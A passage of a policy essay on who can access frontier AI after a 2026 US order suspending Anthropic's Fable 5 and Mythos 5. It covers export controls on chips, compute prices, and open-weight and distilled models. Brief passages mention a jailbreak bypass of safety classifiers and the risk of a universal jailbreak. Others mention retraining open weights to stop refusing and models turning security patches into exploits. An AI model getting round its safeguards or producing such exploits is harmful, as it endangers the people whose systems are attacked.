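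An interested party ran these tests, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. If the results are right, the order denied foreign customers a capability that they could get from a Chinese model. But the government may have been thinking of the next bypass. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock many dangerous abilities at once, and by then it might be too late to withdraw the model. Anthropic says nobody had found one in Fable 5 after thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US and British governments.

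Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that the US government did so through a letter that gave no details of the danger, and without a transparent legal process. Foreign customers had even more reason to object, because they lost access under a procedure that did not require anyone to hear their case.

The settlement also left some users worse off. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time but also more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose work resembles an attack gets a weaker model.

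### What foreign governments and firms lost

Most foreign customers lost fairly little in practice. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, too short a time for many businesses to come to depend on it, and customers could go back to an older Claude model. Americans also lost access to Fable 5.

Organisations using Mythos for defence lost more. Foreign members that joined Glasswing on 2 June had access for barely ten days before the order. Some members kept the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic seems to have decided case by case which ones did, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. American security firms kept it, but a European agency did not. The difference was official from 26 June, when over 100 American organisations had the newer model and no foreign ones did. No one appears to have estimated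 how many flaws foreign members would have found in those weeks.

Foreign governments also lost confidence that they could rely on American AI. Fortune (2026) describes panic among politicians around the world and new calls, especially in Europe, for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing facilities and data under a country's own control. Some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch". France cited the episode when it announced it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. Even before the suspension, Mythos had made middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Now they also had to worry about whether they could get the tools to stop attacks.

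IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that Washington probably didn't mean to cut off its allies. In its account, officials wanted to deal with a security problem and used export controls because no other legal tool was ready. The models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees about the motive but finds it more alarming, because it means the United States could cut off its allies without seriously considering them.

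IAPP's comparison with American users holds only until 26 June, after which nationality determined who regained access to Mythos 5. Even so, the evidence fits neglect better than hostility, because the US government reopened Fable 5 worldwide four days later.

Foreign users may also have benefited from Anthropic's inability to tell them apart from Americans. While everyone was cut off, large American customers had the same interest in ending the suspension as a bank in Jakarta. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and they would lose the support of American customers who also wanted access restored.

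Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) explains that whoever has legal authority over a model's owner has authority over the model wherever it runs. Foreign customers therefore cannot escape that authority by moving their data or renting servers at home. China has a similar power over its developers, which must register their models with the state before releasing them to the public. The argument applies to models that the owner still controls, and less to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

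### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 raised the same worries before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

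The preview began in late June with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). Government experts tested the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company limited the preview at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. According to The Information, Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration "pushed" for the limits and then gave a "green light". A White House official denied this and told Axios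 that "no such permission is required or granted". Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later wrote that the government had "barred" the public release.

None of these accounts describes a legal order like the one Anthropic received, so "barred" is too strong, but "request" understates the pressure on OpenAI. The request came less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic, its main rival, to withdraw two models. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to Bove. OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. The White House also had a reason to call the arrangement voluntary, because an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June rules out compulsory licences for AI models. The order sets up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up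 to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

For a customer outside the group of 20, a request had the same result as an order, but a request may be harder to contest. When a government issues an order, someone can ask it to explain the decision or ask a court to review it. When a company informally agrees to leave customers out, the government and the company can each say the other was responsible.

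OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become normal, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. The process also delays OpenAI's sales, which gives the company a commercial reason to oppose it. Anthropic's voluntary restriction in April had the same effect on outsiders. Mythos never became a fully public product. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from the user guide mythos.one.

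### When exclusion costs the most

A few weeks without the best model may be a nuisance or a serious loss, depending on what else is available. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), compares possible futures by how fast the best models improve and by the frontier premium, which is the gap between those models and cheap or open alternatives. These two variables produce four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

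Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and it is where exclusion costs the most. The four combinations affect an excluded country or firm differently:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | It loses little and has time to switch | It has worse tools, but also time to negotiate or catch up |
| **Fast progress** | It loses little by being excluded, but must adapt quickly to AI itself | It has much worse tools and may fall further behind each month |

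In Winter-Levy's account, Chokepoint World comes about if huge amounts of computing power keep producing large gains and one company or a small group can stop others from copying its models. Developers would have to protect their methods and prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers, and the United States would have to keep its lead in chips. The United States would then have a strong reason to restrict the best models and the power to do so. Allies might negotiate access for their government agencies, but the public would get very little access. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the events of June.

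A country excluded from the best models can fall further behind in capability even if the cheap alternatives stay the same number of months behind, because the gap also depends on how fast the best models improve. Suppose the alternatives are always six months behind and capability can be measured on a single scale. If the best models double in capability every year, they are 1.4 times as capable as the alternatives. If they double every four months, they are 2.8 times as capable.

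In cybersecurity, a defender's safety also depends on which models attackers can use. A bank with a mediocre model may be safe if attackers have nothing better, but it is in danger if they get a model like Mythos. Restricting Mythos protects outsiders only until attackers have that model or one equally good. Outsiders then lose that protection and still lack the tool that members have used to repair their systems.

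The events of June do not clearly show how large the frontier premium was. It was close to zero for the flaws in Amazon's report, since much weaker models could find them, but it may have been large for harder work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Exclusion might therefore matter little to a hospital that needs to find simple mistakes in its software, but a great deal to a company that maintains a widely used operating system.

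GPT-5.6 gave customers a second model with abilities close to those of Mythos Preview. American companies then had an alternative if one developer raised its prices or refused to serve them. Foreign governments gained less security than American companies did, because the US government had just restricted both developers within the same month.

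## Who gets chips and computing power

A company that loses access to an American model can switch to an open-weight one, but needs chips to run it. In 2026 paying for chips is not enough to get them quickly, because suppliers favour customers who order early, in bulk and for several years, which few small buyers can do. The US government also restricts who may buy the best chips abroad and, since November, who may rent them.

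### From the factory to the rented chip

An advanced AI chip combines a processor, which TSMC usually makes, with high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data. Few factories can package the two together. Chip designers such as Nvidia reserve all this capacity well in advance, and the major producers of high-bandwidth memory have already committed their supply for 2026, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). Small buyers don't take part in these reservations, so they depend on how much the designers manage to order.

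Cloud companies and AI developers then buy the finished chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, expects to invest up to $200 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Small buyers wait behind such orders. Indian founders and investors told Rediff that deliveries take three to four months. Juspay, a payments company in Bengaluru that can afford to pay in advance, has been promised its chips in three to six months. One investor said such a wait can make an engineering team lose a whole quarter, which is far worse than using a chip a generation old.

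Most small developers rent computing power. Earlier in the boom, they could rent it without a long commitment. As frontier developers took up the spare capacity, cloud providers began to require multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Some start-ups must also find a guarantor.

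Contract terms can matter more than the hourly price. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. At $2.74 an hour, the going rate for Nvidia's H100 in October 2026, renting them for two months would cost about $470,000. A three-year contract for the same chips at the same rate would cost $8.6 million, and a 30% down payment would be $2.6 million.

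A long contract also forces a young company to guess how many customers it will have. If it rents too much computing power, the payments can bankrupt it, and if it rents too little, it has to turn users away. Some start-ups have overestimated demand and now resell what they don't need, which lets other companies rent for shorter periods. Some use chips from providers with poor security or unreliable equipment because they can find nothing better.

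Large developers also run short of computing power, but they have other ways to get it, such as asking rivals. Anthropic asked Meta for capacity in 2026, and Meta declined for the time being. Anthropic's deal to rent data centres from xAI followed a co-founder's visit to Elon Musk.

### How much prices have risen

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by Hindustan Times. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* puts the increase at 20–70% for AI chips in general. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from Ornn, found that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Andreessen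 Horowitz invests in AI companies and so benefits if demand looks strong, but the other sources also report increases.

The price also depends on the buyer. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rental prices was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the advertised rate, a small customer would pay 29% more than the index price.

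Rents have risen even though supply is growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so demand must be growing faster still. Rents alone don't show how much of that demand comes from the largest firms, and start-ups add to it themselves. The change in contract terms is more direct evidence that the largest customers are crowding out small ones, because providers changed the terms as frontier developers took up the capacity. Small customers' access could get worse, since Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

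### Memory for phones and laptops

AI has also raised the price of memory for people who never rent an AI chip. The same few manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and the ordinary memory in phones, laptops and servers, so they can't use the same factory space for both. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand of memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers, mostly AI data centres. In early 2026 the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter.

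Memory prices have always swung between glut and shortage, so AI may not account for the whole increase. But if a school pays more for laptops because data centres have bid up the price of memory, the AI boom has harmed a third party, in a way that is particularly hard to trace.

### Compute in exchange for a stake

Some start-ups get their chips through investors. In July Y Combinator opened a computing cluster for the companies it backs. Other venture capital firms reserve chips to rent to their start-ups, or guarantee the start-ups' contracts. Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies, tells computing suppliers about a start-up before deciding whether to invest, so that chips will be available. This helps the founders those investors choose and makes other founders wait longer for chips.

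When a large cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer typically agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's computing services. If the investment is $100 million and the developer has to spend $70 million of it this way, the developer gets $70 million worth of computing services and $30 million to use freely. The cloud company gets shares in the developer and $70 million in sales, minus the cost of providing the service.

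In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on three such partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had acquired rights to a share of the developers' equity or revenue, along with some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. They could also learn sensitive technical and commercial information about developers whose products compete with their own. The staff warned that developers might find it harder to change suppliers, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

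OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the most valuable companies in the world on these terms, so the bargain can benefit the weaker party. Anthropic could also use the competition between two cloud companies to negotiate. A developer with only one offer is more vulnerable. Arcee, which builds open-source models, had a deal with a single infrastructure partner for both money and computing capacity, but it collapsed when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule.

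### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's 72% estimate for the United States, based on customs and production data, measures computing power, not the number of chips. Since 2022, China has received about 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures.

The United States received 60–63% of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Other countries can still receive more computing power than before even as their share falls. If total sales grew 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, the amount going to the rest of the world rose by roughly 80%.

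Two other methods give a similar American share. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the electrical capacity of data centres it identifies as built for AI, and finds that the United States had 67% of it in 2024. Under published expansion plans, ten countries would have 93% of the total by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of known AI supercomputers and gives the United States about 75% of the total and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France have only marginal shares, although they long had some of the best scientific supercomputers.

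All three methods record where the machines are, but the people using them may be elsewhere. Chips in Malaysia count as Malaysian even when a Chinese company rents them. African companies and researchers mostly rent from data centres in Europe or the United States, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). They pay to move their data, wait longer for responses and often have to store information under another country's laws. Africa has about 256 data centres of any kind, a quarter of them in South Africa, while Britain has 540. These counts don't include the size of each building, so they probably understate the gap in AI compute. Unreliable electricity is one reason global companies build outside Africa.

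### What US export controls now forbid

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but does not ban all of them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began to consider applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

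The seller must also show that the exports will not take factory capacity from American customers. The conditions include no such protection for buyers in India or Brazil, who could wait longer if a manufacturer fills Chinese orders first.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips got round the restrictions by renting them in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's guidance had said that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. According to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, as the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk recounts in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.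 The estimate is rough, since ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third in April.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. Its main parts are:

- **Renting to Chinese companies.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre gives companies based in China, or owned by a parent there, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.
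- **Chips already abroad.** A data centre that starts renting chips to such customers above the limit needs a licence even if it bought the chips earlier for another purpose. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.
- **Checks on customers.** Suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the centre cannot or will not say, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.
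- **Five named countries.** Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a licence whoever will use them, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier reports the shipments every month.

The limit on renting also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. These include very poor countries such as Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though few companies there would want to rent that many chips. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

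Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests the Bureau doubted it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill. The Bureau now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this will probably surprise many companies in South-East Asia that believed they were obeying the law.

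Enforcement is also uncertain, and data centres inside the United States are not covered. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a ChinaTalk discussion with the former US official Chris McGuire, raises the worry that Chinese customers will move from Malaysia to northern Virginia. Malaysian operators would then lose the business, but China's access to compute would not fall. ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to close this gap.

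### Countries caught between the two

The US government had reasons for naming the five countries. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, according to McGuire, and imported far more than the size of their economies would suggest. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

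But the rule also applies to local buyers with no Chinese customers. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects difficulties for telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected, because American buyers don't need the country licence. People in these countries can therefore keep using AI, but American cloud companies can get new chips more easily than their local rivals, which makes it harder for the region to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

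Malaysia has the most to lose because it built the most capacity, partly for Chinese customers. It has approved data-centre investments worth about $95 billion since 2021. Shares in two of its data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. An analyst quoted in the article said an earlier US chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. Waiting for a licence can be costly even if it is eventually granted, because lenders are reluctant to finance a data centre when nobody knows when its chips will arrive.

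Some buyers could benefit. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers rent chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. If they have to give these up, operators will look for other tenants and may lower their prices. Singapore has begun talks with Washington about trusted access for its companies, and it could make the region more attractive to investors by tightening its own controls.

The Bureau can add countries to the list. It may also impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A small country that had no part in writing the rule therefore has to police its data centres to American standards or risk losing its supply.

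### Public computers

Universities and small companies can sometimes use computers that governments provide free or below the market price. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists LUMI in Finland, Isambard-AI in Britain and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource among such facilities. The American pilot began in January 2024 and offers researchers free computing time, some of it donated by companies. It had supported several hundred projects by 2025. European start-ups can apply for free time on the EU's shared supercomputers. In 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

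India subsidises chips that private companies own. By late 2025 its scheme had gathered over 38,000 of them, at an average price of 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour. That is roughly a quarter of the October 2026 market rate for an H100, though the pool includes cheaper chips. The scheme allotted 4,096 H100s to one start-up, Sarvam, to build a model for Indian languages. The subsidy lowers the price for those who get access, but the delays Rediff describes a year later show that it has not ended the shortage.

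All of this is small beside private capacity. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. India's scheme would provide only 0.2% of that even if every chip in it were as powerful as an H100. The Indian government budgeted about $1.2 billion over five years for its entire AI programme. Alphabet invests $200 billion a year, which is $1.2 billion every two days or so.

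A public computer can still be very useful to users with modest needs. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, which is far too few to compete with a frontier developer but enough to run 45 projects at once, each the size of the one that the Y Combinator start-up could not find a contract for.

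## What weaker parties gain from price competition and open models

A small firm that cannot get chips can still pay a developer or cloud company by the token to run a model for it. Competition has made this far cheaper, even though chip rents rose in 2026. Customers gain most when a cheap model is good enough for their work.

### How rivalry lowers the price

The next-best alternative limits what the developer of a closed model can charge. Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $1, and a customer would pay $3 more for a closed model's better work. The closed model's developer can charge up to $4. If the open model improves until the closed model's work is worth only $1 more to the customer, and the open model's price falls to 50 cents, the limit drops to $1.50. A customer who was paying $4 saves $2.50 without switching.

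Sellers of open-weight models compete more directly, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, every day from 22 August to 19 November 2026. Of 732 price changes, 97% were for open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of closed ones. Four in ten changes went back to an earlier price, so the changes reflect active competition more than a steady decline in prices.

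Closed developers cut prices most where customers had good alternatives. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by 80%. It cut the mid-tier model's price by 20% and left the flagship's unchanged, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny*. OpenAI credited more efficient systems, Axios reports in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). But Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that, on OpenAI's own chart, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model at the old price. Competition therefore gave OpenAI a reason to pass the savings from efficiency on to customers.

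Prices for the best models fell later and by less. In November Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than its predecessor, the same price OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Some low prices are temporary. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December, as oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026) records.

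### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from 7% to over 90% a year, mainly because researchers measure different prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matches 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, then estimates how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Epoch AI estimates the cost of completing tasks, allowing for different models and settings.

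| What the estimate follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| The same models' list prices (Zhu) | 7% |
| List prices across the market, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score (*The Price of Progress*) | 80–90% |
| Cost of completing tasks (Epoch AI) | 92% |

Zhu's figures cover January 2025 to July 2026, and the 95% interval for the 40% fall is 10% to 59%. The whole fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Zhu found no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026, but the data end just as the price war began and exclude private discounts.

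The faster estimates mostly apply to customers who always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job. A customer who stays with one model sees a price drop closer to 7%. Switching doesn't explain the whole difference, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the faster estimates imply. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on larger models' answers, which would make the price of a given level of ability seem to fall faster than it does.

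Competition explains only part of the fall in AI prices. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes roughly a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. It also finds that running frontier models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, so customers who insist on the best model may see their bills rise.

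### What $100 a month buys

A small firm might have $100 a month to spend on checking supplier invoices with AI. Each invoice takes 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The prices come from Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), Woolf, and Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), and assume the same mix of input and output.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Invoices for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 357,000 |
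| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | $4.81 | 5,200 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | $1.20 | 20,800 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.45 | 55,600 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | 125,000 |

The 2024 model was very cheap but only about as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2022. By January 2026 the firm could buy much better work. Kimi K2.5 had the same score as GPT-5.2 on a widely used index, and by choosing it the firm got four times as much work for the same money. By November the firm's budget covered 24 times as many invoices as it had with GPT-5.2.

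The cheaper models do not match GPT-5.2 on every task. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a stronger model than GPT-5.2. Luna scores higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, but on a test of recalling details from long texts it scores 41%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. Luna should be able to handle an invoice, but a firm searching a 500-page contract might need the expensive model.

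Few small firms have 125,000 invoices. For a firm with 1,000 a month, the monthly bill falls from $19 to 80 cents, which saves less than an hour's work costs in a rich country. Cheap tokens matter much more to a start-up whose product uses them all day.

### Why followers give their models away

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in 2024 that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational, but that a laggard might do it "to stir things up". Moonshot later became one of the main publishers of open-weight models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) finds several motives that reinforce one another. A free model takes pricing power from American rivals, brings prestige, and lets Chinese developers build on one another's work. It also attracts customers for other services. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said the company's open models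 increase demand for computing, which Alibaba sells through its cloud business.

Chinese developers also have less revenue to lose. The six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Another explanation for this openness is that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve millions of customers themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues reject it because Alibaba has the most computing power in China and publishes the most models. That is good evidence about Alibaba, but a chip shortage could still influence smaller developers. Fortune (2026) lists limited access to advanced computing among the pressures on Chinese companies to be open, along with tighter capital and smaller profits at home.

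Besides a low price, open models let users choose among several hosts, keep sensitive records on their own machines and adapt the model. Yang gives the example of a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on Moonshot's K2. A government can also keep using a downloaded model if a foreign state later restricts access, which may be the most valuable benefit for countries that cannot afford to train their own.

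### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. It puts the average gap for the first months of 2026 at four months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5.

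The gap is wider for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. These are different tests, so they don't prove that the overall gap has grown since spring.

Other measures compare scores at a single moment. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between models' answers, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026 (Stanford HAI, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months later, but by then Fable 5 was well ahead, scoring 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

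Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number for the gap doesn't show which abilities open models have. A customer should care mainly about how well they do its own task. For coding, at least, open models became a serious alternative in mid-2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks on which Anthropic built its fortune.

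### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation helps trailing developers catch up. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters and avoids some of the research that went into them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

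On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that the agencies said the companies hid their requests by sending them through several channels and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

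China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded the next day and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The commerce ministry had claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

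The two governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China could "never get ahead" because it distils American models. Kotasthane and colleagues cite researchers who found that Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and that an earlier Kimi model was closer to one Claude model in how it used tools than some Claude models are to each other. This suggests that Claude's answers were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of Kimi's ability came from them, or whether Moonshot collected them itself or found some on the web.

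TechNode (2026) offers other reasons for China's low costs. Chinese developers use smaller models, activate fewer parameters for each task, keep their chips busier and pay less for electricity. Both accounts can be right, because these reasons mostly explain why Chinese models are cheap to run, while distillation would help explain how they became good so quickly.

Distillation gives outsiders affordable access to AI abilities sooner. Like open-weight models, it also weakens the first-mover advantage that encourages early release. But developers have less reason to pay for research if rivals can quickly copy the results. Customers could also lose out from the dispute. CNA reports that Bessent threatened sanctions in July and that the United States was considering restrictions on foreign open models.

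### What a free model does not provide

The largest open models need more hardware than most small firms could afford. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, it fills 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 chip holds 80. Running it takes at least 35 chips, which would cost about $70,000 a month at October's rental price. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would roughly halve the cost. Most small users will pay a host by the token or run a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched or outperformed the frontier models of a year earlier.

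Speakers of many languages get less for their money. Models learn from text, and most languages have little of it online. Models also often split text in these languages into more tokens. If a document takes three times as many tokens in Odia as in English, the same budget covers a third as many documents at the same price per token. Some open models nominally support over 100 languages, but developers rarely test every language equally well. A government or university can adapt an open model to perform better in a neglected language, but it has to find the data and pay for the training.

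Users can keep an open model they have downloaded, but its developer may not release the next one openly. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, has released its Muse Spark models as closed products, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed too. In July the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, perhaps as a six-month delay before publication. They think other developers would fill the gap, but argue that if this took 12 to 18 months, China would have real leverage over countries that had built on its models.

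Attackers get the same open models as everyone else. A developer can block dangerous requests on its own servers, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing them. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

Cheap models also make a small firm's product easier to copy. Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for a coding assistant and pays a developer $8 for tokens, which leaves it $12. If those tokens cost the developer $3 to provide, the developer could sell its own version for $15 and also keep $12. An open model would reduce the start-up's bill, but every competitor could use it too, so the start-up would need something they lack, such as specialised data or customers' trust. Kotasthane and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into the software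 around the model, which controls what the model can access and do. Many start-ups sell this kind of software.

### Who has actually benefited

Falling prices help weaker parties only if they use AI, and adoption doesn't depend only on where developers are located. In Stanford HAI's comparison, people in Singapore, which has no frontier developer, were far more likely to use generative AI than Americans. But Singapore is rich and well connected, so it is a poor guide to what cheap models have done for Kenya or Bolivia.

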